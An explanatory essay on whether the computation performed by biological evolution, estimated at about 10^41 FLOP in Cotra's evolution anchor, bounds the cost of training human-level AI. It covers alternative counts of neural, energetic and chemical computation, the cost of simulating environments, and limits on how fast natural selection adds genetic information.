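# How efficiently evolution searched for intelligence, and whether its total computation bounds the cost of training general AI

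## What the evolution anchor claims and what "efficient" means

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI system with roughly human-level general intelligence. It sets that amount equal to all the computation that animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known version in 2020, which is about 10^41 FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Some forecasters treat this figure as an upper limit, reasoning that engineers should need no more computation than a blind process used to reach human intelligence. The limit could be just above the amount actually needed or many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above it. The size of that gap depends on how efficiently evolution searched, and "efficiently" has several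 meanings, under which the answer can differ greatly.

### Evolution as a search

An organism's DNA sequence is its genotype, and the traits that result from it, from bone length to behaviour, are its phenotype. Offspring inherit DNA with occasional copying errors, called mutations. Mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs, so most have no noticeable effect or do harm, and a few help. In sexual species, recombination adds variety by giving each egg or sperm cell a new mixture of the parent's two sets of chromosomes, so useful mutations from different individuals can end up in one descendant.

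Some phenotypes leave more surviving offspring than others. Biologists call this reproductive success "fitness", and natural selection is the resulting tendency of high-fitness genotypes to become more common. But a rabbit with slightly better hearing than its siblings can still drown before it breeds. Such accidents randomly shift gene frequencies in any finite population, which is called genetic drift. Drift is strongest in small populations, where it can eliminate a helpful mutation or spread a mildly harmful one.

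A fitness landscape places every possible genotype next to those that differ from it by a single mutation, with height representing fitness. Mutation spreads a population onto neighbouring points, and selection moves it uphill without foresight. If every neighbouring genotype is less fit, the population tends to stay on its local peak, even when a much higher one is a few mutations away. In this sense, evolution is a search through genotypes in which each trial requires one living organism.

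### Training as a search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the network takes an input, such as the opening words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a guess at the next word. The training program measures the error, then uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would affect it. This calculation covers every parameter at once, and its result is called the gradient. The program uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce the error, then repeats the procedure on more data, often millions of times.

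*Forecasting transformative AI*, by Cotra's colleague Karnofsky, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. That is roughly right, but training uses gradients to calculate which way to adjust a model's parameters, rather than trying random changes as evolution does through mutation.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six FLOP per parameter per item of data. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion word fragments, so its training took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The evolution anchor is more than seventeen orders of magnitude larger. Both figures are total amounts of computation, whereas the speed of a computer or a brain is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A slow machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

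### From an analogy to a budget

The argument is decades older than the estimate. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) observed that finding the best arrangement of many components usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Building in stages avoids most of this work, because effort then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and linearly with the number of stages. Evolution and engineering both face this constraint, so Moravec reasoned that whatever exists in nature cannot be impossibly hard to design. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people managed it, and octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains separately, from a common ancestor with only a primitive nerve net.

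Moravec then calculated the computing power needed to run a brain. He compared the human visual system with a PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, found the machine 1.6 million times too slow, and thought electronics could close a gap of that size in ten years. He did not include the computation needed to find the right program. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Cotra saw this omission as the main fault of the older brain-based forecasts, which estimated the cost of a computer that could run the human brain but underestimated the search for the software.

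The philosopher David Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a compact form in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles; if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two different arguments in this line of thought. Both start from the same pair of premises:

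1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

"Non-hard" means, roughly, that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with something similar. The argument from problem difficulty continues:

3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
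4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces premises 3 and 4 with a claim about hardware:

3\*. Computers will soon be fast enough to match the cumulative optimisation of natural selection in humanity's past by running genetic algorithms, which are programs that mutate, recombine and select candidate solutions.

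Premise 3 contains no quantities, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that its support has to come from outside biology, for instance from confidence in the ingenuity of AI researchers. Someone with enough of that confidence hardly needs evolution as evidence. Premise 3\* is easier to test. They estimate that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to rerun a billion years of nervous systems in one year, when the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16. Another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, would not have closed the gap. The premise therefore holds only if engineers can search with much less computation than evolution used. They left the size of that reduction open, writing that it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

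### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecasts when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would speed up economic growth about tenfold. It first estimates the FLOP that training would take with 2020 methods, then projects when that much computation will become affordable. For the first step, Cotra used six hypotheses, called anchors, and assigned each a probability. The table gives their medians as summarised by the research group Epoch AI, and their probabilities as listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

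| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same; feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same; feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
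| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The "horizon" is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Training with a longer horizon takes more computation because the model must run for longer to get each piece of feedback.

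The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors differ in how much of evolution's work AI developers would have to repeat. The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write down the learning algorithm a baby is born with and only have to run it for the length of a childhood. The evolution anchor assumes that they must first find this algorithm, using as much computation as evolution did. The genome anchor also requires them to find it, but assumes they can search a genome-sized space about as efficiently as machine learning searches for ordinary models. The median estimates for the genome and evolution anchors are eight orders of magnitude apart. Part of that gap reflects an implicit guess at how much more efficient a gradient-based search would be than natural selection, but the two totals were also calculated from different inputs, and nobody measured the difference in efficiency.

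Cotra justifies the evolution anchor by saying that AI developers' network designs and training methods will probably turn out "about as efficient as natural selection". Sempere quotes this reasoning in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 10 percent without a derivation, starting from equal weights and adjusting them by judgement, and told Filan that assigning the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. Most of the criticism was also about the weights. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, and others thought that nothing using less computation than evolution was likely to work.

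"About as efficient" supports an estimate but not, by itself, a ceiling, since a method could be somewhat less efficient than natural selection and need more than 10^41 FLOP. Cotra allowed for this in the final row of the table. Other writers have been more willing to treat the number as a bound. Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis very conservative, arguing that machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection's trial and error, and later defended the whole framework on similar grounds in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Astral Codex Ten describes the 10^41 figure as useful only as "an extreme upper bound". Sempere finds the idea of a bound more persuasive than the report's modest weight suggests, and therefore objects to how Cotra computed it.

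### What an upper bound requires

Three things would make evolution's total a safe ceiling: the count includes everything the search used, the search did not succeed by luck, and AI training searches at least as well. A rough formula shows how they combine. Let C be the counted computation, 10^41 FLOP. Then

cost of training ≈ C × k / (p × r)

where k corrects for whatever the count left out, p is the chance that a rerun of evolution with the same resources would reach human-level intelligence, and r is how many times more progress AI training makes per FLOP than evolution did.

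The factor k is 1 if nervous systems are the only thing a developer has to simulate. Sempere doubts that they are. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a rerun of evolution would need a world for its animals to live in. Simulating that world might take about as much computation as a video game like Minecraft, around 500 billion FLOP/s, or more than today's supercomputers can deliver. But Shulman and Bostrom think a purpose-built environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and that a test of competence could take far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life. Cotra's count also starts with the first neurons, so it leaves out any earlier groundwork. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum for the view that some of this groundwork mattered, since the organisation of the genome was itself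 a valuable representation for later evolution to work with.

If p is 1 in 1,000, a developer who copied evolution's method would need about a thousand attempts on average, assuming they learned nothing from the failures. We can't infer p from our own existence, because every species able to ask about p lives on a planet where the search succeeded (an observation selection effect).

10^41 FLOP is an upper bound whenever r × p is at least as large as k, and the more r × p exceeds k, the looser the bound. An unfavorable value for one variable can therefore be offset by the others. As a made-up example, if the environment multiplies the computation by 100, the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, and training is a billion times more efficient per FLOP, the bound holds with four orders of magnitude to spare. If training were only a thousand times more efficient, the computation required would be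 100 times the supposed bound.

### Four measures of efficiency

Most complaints about evolution's slowness concern progress per generation. The essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, for example, starts its case with a single beneficial mutation and the question of how slow evolution is. The number of generations matters less to someone buying computation than to a breeder, because a generation may contain ten organisms or 10^21.

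Evolution looks more efficient when measured by the number of organisms it tested. Baum, as cited by Shulman and Bostrom, estimated that very roughly 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and argued that this is too few for evolution to have worked by brute force. Even 10^40 trials would only be enough for a blind search to test every DNA sequence of about 66 letters, and the human genome has about three billion.

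But organisms differ enormously in how much they compute. Cotra's figures are about 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode worm and 10^15 for a human, so efficiency per organism is a poor guide to efficiency per FLOP. Suppose that twenty genetic switches have one best combination, and that fitness rises with every switch in the right position. One search uses 1,048,576 worms, one for each possible combination, and finds the best in a single generation. Another raises one human at a time, flips one switch in each generation and keeps the change if it helps. It needs 21 humans and 21 generations. Per organism, the human search is about 50,000 times more efficient. But a worm that lives for a couple of weeks performs around 10^10 FLOP, against 10^24 for a human over thirty years. The worm search therefore uses about 10^16 FLOP and the human search about 2 × 10^25, so the human search is about two billion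 times less efficient per FLOP.

The factor r measures progress per FLOP, so it also depends on what counts as progress. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. If only two of the twenty switches affected intelligence, nine-tenths of the improvement in either search would be useless to an AI developer, however well the search improved fitness. Shulman and Bostrom list several real cases. Selection often works against bigger brains because they consume energy and delay maturity. Deadly environments leave little time for learning to become useful. Much selection also goes into the arms race between immune systems and parasites. An engineer could avoid much of this by rewarding intelligence directly, which would raise r. It is hard to say by how much, because some apparent detours, such as the evolution of eyes or hands, may have created the conditions in which intelligence was useful.

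## How the computation performed by evolution is counted

The counted computation, C, is the product of three rough numbers. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, around the time that animals split from other complex life, and Cotra rounds this to 10^16 seconds. (An exact conversion gives nearly twice that, a small error by the standards of this subject.) For the number of animals alive at any moment, Cotra uses nematodes, the tiny worms that fill soils and seabeds. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, so the calculation takes 10^21 as the average population over the whole period. Each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The total is therefore

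10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra treated tiny animals such as nematodes as typical because they have probably been numerous throughout evolutionary history. One human brain performs a hundred billion times as much computation as a worm's, and today's eight billion humans together perform almost as much as all the nematodes, 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s against 10^25. But Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million, which would have supplied less than a thousandth of the worms' total.

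The length of time can't be far wrong. The population is less certain, because estimates for living nematodes already span a factor of 100 and nobody can count those alive 500 million years ago. The least certain input is the 10^4 FLOP/s, since neurons don't do arithmetic and any figure depends on how their activity is converted into FLOP. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so Cotra's figure amounts to a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two ways to do the conversion. One counts a FLOP whenever a neuron or a connection could fire, and the other counts the FLOP a computer would need to model the cell's dynamics accurately.

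The same problem affects estimates for the human brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, depending on whether one counts only the spikes that neurons send or also the slower chemical signalling around them. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the survey behind Cotra's brain figure, by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, includes a wider range of estimates, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the right figure for a synapse is a thousand times higher than Cotra assumed, the evolution anchor is too.

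### Counting neurons instead of worms

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the total number of neurons by starting with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at once. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. This figure is deliberately generous, because most small insects probably have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to include crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals gives a total of 10^25.

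They then priced the simulation of one neuron at several levels of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real cell, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the cell into many compartments cost another three or four orders of magnitude, and models that treat groups of neurons as units save two or three compared with the simple one. The whole range is therefore about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Running a billion years in one year multiplies everything by 10^9:

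- Low end: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs support a range of 10^34 to 10^44, but they published a range of 10^31 to 10^44. Their low end would mean that each neuron performs one FLOP every 15 minutes.

These speeds are for a machine that runs for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP (the low end as printed would give 3 × 10^38). Cotra's 10^41 is at the bottom of the corrected range, and the number would be much larger if a rerun of evolution needs realistic neurons.

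*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) gives a third estimate close to Cotra's, around 10^25 operations per second. It starts from the two billion tonnes of carbon in the world's animals, assumes that brains make up one per cent of it, and allows a billionth of a gram and 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. The inputs to the three calculations make their close agreement weaker confirmation than it seems. The worm row below uses the nematode's 302 neurons.

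| Estimate | Neurons alive at once | Operations per neuron per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 | 33 | 10^25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 |
| Kurian | 2 × 10^22 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^25 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 500 in the number of neurons and by a factor of 1,000 in the computation per neuron, but these differences happen to cancel. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, combining the largest values of both would give 10^44 FLOP, and combining the smallest would give 2 × 10^38. This range of nearly six orders of magnitude is a fairer measure of the uncertainty in the total, and it doesn't include uncertainty about whether neurons are the right thing to count.

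### Energy, chemistry and atoms

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, estimated how much computation Earth's energy supply could support, without considering neurons. The calculation, which Ahuja and Schmidt set out step by step, uses Landauer's principle, under which the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information is proportional to temperature. Earth takes in and radiates away about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, a year's energy would be enough for 10^47 erasures.

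Erdil then reduced the estimate for four reasons. Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which lowers the estimate by two orders of magnitude. A single FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which lowers it by two or three more. Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum, which removes another four or five, and most of Earth's energy doesn't contribute to evolution, which removes another two or three. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Using the largest value for every reduction would give a billion-year total of 10^43, and using the smallest would give 10^46.

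Ahuja and Schmidt liked this method because physicists know Earth's energy budget well, but they thought Landauer's limit would overstate evolution's computation. They replaced it with the energy a human uses per FLOP, assuming that a joule used by a human yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight, about half of which never reaches the ground. Their upper bound was 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the whole body's energy consumption and 6 × 10^40 based on the brain's alone. Their best guesses were 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 respectively.

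These bounds support Cotra's figure less than their closeness to it suggests. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Dividing a billion years of Earth's energy by that gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10^40 requires cutting the total by another six or seven orders of magnitude, and the size of that cut is a judgement about how little of the energy went into processing information. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and themselves call the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird". They also note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process did, so even a firm limit on what nature computed would not limit the resources needed to simulate it.

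Other counts include much more of the activity in living things. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count elementary chemical events, such as a leaf pigment absorbing a photon, a bond forming or breaking, or a synapse releasing a molecule of neurotransmitter. They estimate that life on Earth has performed 10^50 to 10^52 of these events. In a human, neurons and synapses account for at most a few per cent of them. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) counts the copying of DNA into RNA, which would reach 10^39 operations per second if every cell transcribed all of its DNA at once. That is at least 10,000 times the rate Lloyd and Reilly estimate for all of life's chemistry, so it is a capacity that cells never come close to using.

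*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by Meandering Moose, counts operations at the level of atoms. It assumes one operation per second for each of the 10^28 atoms in a person, then multiplies by 10^10 people, by a million for other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^60 (the post prints 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt corrected). Ahuja and Schmidt consider one operation per atom per second far too low for a molecular simulation and the factor of a million arbitrary. Kurian uses an unrelated method and also arrives at 10^60, as an upper bound for all complex cells. This method assumes that cells compute with quantum states in their protein fibres at up to 10^13 operations per second. Experiments support the existence of these states, but their use for computation is a conjecture.

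| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy, used as efficiently as a human uses it | 2 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP (upper bounds) |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of worm-sized animals | 10^41 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Simulation of all neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Erdil | Computation that Earth's energy could support | 10^45 FLOP |
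| Lloyd and Reilly | Chemical events in all living things | 10^50 to 10^52 events |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Motion of atoms in organisms and their surroundings | 10^60 operations |

Meandering Moose makes a reasonable argument for the larger counts. When a child learns, the brain's activity improves the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity and ignore the heart's. Evolution improves DNA through the survival of whole animals. A worm's neurons have no special status in this process, because poor digestion kills a worm as surely as poor sensing does.

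This is right about selection, but it doesn't follow that a developer has to simulate every atom. A simulation only has to work out which animals leave more offspring. It can handle digestion by adding a number to an animal's energy store after each meal, without tracking molecules. Nervous systems are harder to replace with a formula, because the developer wants to test the differences between them. The growth of a brain from its genes, which Cotra's calculation leaves out, is harder to replace for the same reason. Cotra conceded that for the smallest early animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the neurons.

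### The cost of the environment

A rerun of evolution also has to compute each animal's surroundings, because neurons respond to what the animal senses. Sempere raised this objection, and Jennifer Lin made a similar one in a review of Cotra's work. Lin argued that a rerun would need a complex world, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the world. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Lin did not expect this to delay the development of AI but thought it could be a significant part of the computation a rerun would need.

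The available figures for simulating an environment are tiny compared with Cotra's total, but none covers a full environment for evolving animals. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Hardware for a detailed simulation of Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29, less than a hundred-billionth of Cotra's total. Sempere's example of a larger machine, a weather supercomputer capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would add 6 × 10^32. However, a weather model doesn't include anything for a worm to eat or burrow through, and the Minecraft figure is based on one player's computer, not on the requirements of 10^21 animals.

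A commenter on Sempere's post tried to account for the environment by adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to the 10^25 FLOP/s estimated for neurons, which would hardly change the total. Spread over Earth's surface, the addition provides nearly 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre square, comparable to a good graphics card. That seems enough for physics and scenery, but it leaves only 4,000 FLOP/s for each of the roughly 200 million nematodes in the square, less than Cotra allows for a nematode's nervous system. Giving every worm the equivalent of a graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that worms mattered so much and would have reserved the detailed simulation for ten billion human-sized creatures, for which the added 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s is ample.

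Others in the discussion disagreed about how much computation such shortcuts can save. Animals and objects move between squares, so the squares can't run independently. Simple organisms also solve hard problems without neurons, such as with their immune systems, and a count based on neurons treats all of that as part of the "environment", where it is easy to overlook. One participant thought recorded data could replace a simulated world and require almost no computation. Another answered that recordings don't change when a learner tries something new, so they would have to cover every action it might take.

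Cotra's report had addressed part of the problem. Programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and Cotra saw no reason why the computation needed for the worlds would grow faster than that needed for the players. If the world needs other intelligent creatures, they can be copies of the model in training. On this view, simulating the environment might double the total computation, which would be well within the estimate's margin of error. But the comparison comes from existing games, and nobody knows whether worlds of that kind would be enough for evolution to produce intelligence.

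Shulman and Bostrom support their purpose-built world by pointing out that AI programs already learned in very abstract settings, such as theorem proving and simple game tournaments, which took almost no computation to simulate. At the other extreme, simulating a world accurately down to the smallest particles would take an impossible amount of computation. Putting robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate it, but would be far too slow, because robots operate in real time and important stretches of evolution could take them millions of years.

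An artificial world that takes little computation to simulate is probably good enough, but relying on one makes the anchor less attractive. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world that could plausibly produce intelligence. They considered including only what human senses can detect, but that would have left out the microbes that helped to shape human evolution, and they found no principled place to stop. They also realised that success would have defeated the purpose, because their number would then have described what they guessed evolution could have managed with, instead of what it used. In the earlier formula, k is close to 1 if a developer can design a good world that takes little computation, and could be 10^7 or more if every worm needs a detailed one.

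### Which animals belong in the count

Living nematodes are distant cousins of humans, although Cotra describes the worms in the calculation as "our ancestors". The wormlike common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also an ancestor of nematodes, and according to Shulman and Bostrom it lived at least 560 million years ago. No nematode since then has passed a gene to a human by descent. Almost all of the 10^41 FLOP therefore occurred in animals whose successes and failures had no direct effect on the genes that build human brains.

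The total for the human lineage alone is easy to estimate, though every input is a guess. If the species ancestral to humans had 10^10 members at any given time, each performing 10^6 FLOP/s, the total over 10^16 seconds would be 10^32 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure.

Such averages understate the contribution of large brains. If 100,000 apes and early humans performed 10^14 FLOP/s each for the last ten million years, their total would be 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Adding a billion small fish, amphibians and early mammals at 10^10 FLOP/s each over 400 million years would bring the total to about 10^35 FLOP. A plausible range for the lineage is therefore 10^32 to 10^35 FLOP, six to nine orders of magnitude below the usual anchor.

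Ahuja and Schmidt give a reason not to stop there. Other species shaped human evolution, because our ancestors adapted to predators, prey, parasites and rivals that were also evolving. A fish whose predators never improved might have settled on a simple reflex for escaping them. Some of the computation in other lineages therefore helped set the problems our lineage had to solve, though probably not all of it did. A simulation needs worms as food or to keep the soil fertile, but it could often use a simple rule for their behaviour instead of running each worm's nervous system.

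Counting only the lineage that led to humans also relies on hindsight, because someone rerunning evolution from the first worms would not know which lineage to keep. How much this matters depends on how many lineages could have produced human-level intelligence and how lucky ours was. If many could have, a developer could pick one early and discard the rest, but if very few could, the abandoned lineages were a necessary part of the search and leaving them out makes the count too low.

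### Effort spent on other things

Shulman and Bostrom argue that an engineer could imitate evolution with much less computation, because even within our own lineage, selection worked on far more than intelligence. Their largest example is the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Evolving it may have taken up much of the selection in Earth's history, whereas a computer just needs electricity. The usual count already leaves this out because it starts at the first nervous systems. That starting point excludes the great majority of organisms, since bacteria and similar microbes number around 5 × 10^30, compared with 10^19 insects. It also assumes that nothing important for intelligence happened earlier.

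Their other examples apply after neurons appeared. Besides the costs of large brains, early deaths and the arms race with parasites, they include:

- **Slow accumulation.** Weak selection for intelligence delays the spread of each improvement, and later improvements that depend on it have to wait.
- **Dead ends.** Populations get stuck on local peaks. An engineer could notice this and encourage more exploration, or provide a series of gradually harder tests.
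- **Repeated mistakes.** Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution makes no use of the fact that different mutations often have similar effects.

Cotra adds two more possible inefficiencies. The size of a wild population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, and may be much larger than an efficient search would need. Reproductive success is also a noisy test of ability, and an engineer could use less noisy tests instead.

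All of these are plausible, but nobody has measured how much computation any of them would save. Shulman and Bostrom suggest 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which shows how little evidence there is. Applied to Cotra's figure, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10^36 FLOP, and 10 would leave 10^31. A saving of 25 would leave 10^16, which a good graphics card can perform in about three hours, so a saving that large can't be right for Cotra's figure. It is only believable near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range of estimates, where it would reduce 3 × 10^51 FLOP to 3 × 10^26, roughly ten times what Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

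The savings also overlap with the choice of which animals to count. Someone who has removed worms from C can't also claim a saving from their parasites or oversized populations. A saving that reduces the computation needed to imitate evolution's search should either lower C or raise r, the advantage of AI training per FLOP, but not both. Cotra believed that developers could easily improve on natural selection in some of these ways, but left the estimate at 10^41, partly as an "easy fudge" for computation she had left out, such as that of the precursors of neurons.

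## How much information selection can add per generation

One way to judge what evolution's 10^41 FLOP achieved is to count the bits of genetic information that selection added. A bit is the amount of information needed to specify which of two equally likely versions of a gene an animal carries. Mutation and drift alone would eventually turn a genome into a random string of DNA letters. A genome's genetic information is how much selection has made it differ from such a random string.

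DNA has four letters, so specifying one takes two bits. If selection fixes n letters and leaves the others to chance, it stores 2n bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain this in terms of repeatability. A second population evolving under identical conditions would end up with the same n letters, but its other letters would probably differ.

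The human genome's three billion letters can hold at most six billion bits. Selection acts against changes to at least 7 per cent of the letters, and counting two bits for each of those gives about 4 × 10^8 bits, or 50 megabytes. But Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that this method can greatly overestimate the information selection has added when genes interact. In the most extreme model they discuss, the effect of every letter depends on all the others. A population that starts with a random genome of five million letters adopts only about 17 helpful mutations before it reaches a local peak, where any further mutation would be harmful. Selection then acts against changes to all five million letters, so counting two bits for each gives ten million bits.

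Peck and Waxman propose measuring the information in an organism by the fraction of all possible types of organism that would be at least as fit as the one observed. If that fraction is one in 2^1000, the organism holds 1,000 bits, to within four bits. This definition is better but harder to use, because it requires some knowledge of how fit the other possible types would be.

### The one-bit limit

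A species can produce only so many offspring, which limits how fast helpful mutations can spread. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to quantify this limit, which a review essay in *Inference* describes as the cost of natural selection. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) used this limit to calculate how fast selection adds information to a genome. Kimura measured that information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance, and showed that selection adds it in proportion to the "substitution load", the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces a worse one.

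Kimura used a load of 0.199, which converts to about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, this gives roughly 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago, which matches Kimura's own estimate. *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2022) re-examines how much load each bit requires.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar limit from 1995. The limit counts only information visible in the phenotype. If half a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes everyone's eyes blue, the species gains one bit. It also gains one bit if the typical variation in body weight narrows from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. For a species in which each couple has N offspring, Worden's limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, so four offspring allow one bit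 and 16 allow three. All the species' traits share this total, so any one trait usually gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a simple version of the argument. If a couple has 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has picked one child in eight, which amounts to three bits of information. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation for the entire gene pool.

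Real rates could be far below the limit. Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. No animal would acquire all 40 bits by luck, so suppose the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance, and its descendants need about 130 generations to become half of the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, and the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation.

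### What recombination changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay got a very different answer from a simple model. Each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one good position per generation if mutation is the only source of variety, but about the square root of G if parents also recombine their genes.

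Suppose that G is 10^8. In a random population, individuals have 50 million good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Selecting the fitter half raises the average by about 4,000. Recombination among the survivors then restores most of the spread, so the next round can gain about as much again. Without recombination, children are near-copies of their parents, and once the fittest lineage has taken over, its members differ only by new mutations.

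After one round, each position is good in 50.004 per cent of individuals, which is hardly different from a coin toss, so MacKay's 4,000 good positions are not 4,000 bits of information as defined above. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) offers a way to convert good positions into bits. In its example, a geneticist in prison can send messages only by breeding flies and releasing them, and a friend outside catches one fly and reads its DNA. The amount of information that selection can put into a genome is the length of the longest message that could reach the friend.

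Watkins's formula, applied to MacKay's model, gives just under half a bit for the first generation of selection, however long the genome is. Later generations exceed the one-bit limit because the information grows with the square of the shift in the share of good versions away from 50 per cent. After 1,000 generations, the genome stores about 460,000 bits. If the population is large enough not to lose good versions by chance, every position becomes good in about 20,000 generations. The genome then stores all 10^8 bits, an average of 5,000 per generation.

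The main objection in Worden's 2022 reply to MacKay is that the effects of real genes don't simply add up. A protein's fold is not the sum of the effects of its DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so their contributions multiply. One wrong detail can make a complex organ such as an eye or a brain useless. Good versions of genes also have to arise by mutation before selection can spread them.

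The point about multiplication is weak. Only the ranking of individuals matters when the fitter half survives, and if every good gene multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individuals with the most good genes still rank highest. The point about useless organs is stronger. If an eye with 99 of its 100 parts working is as bad as no eye, selection can't reward the first 99. Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, found large gains when simulated bacteria could pick up genes from their surroundings. But they too assumed that the effects of genes add up, so their result doesn't answer Worden.

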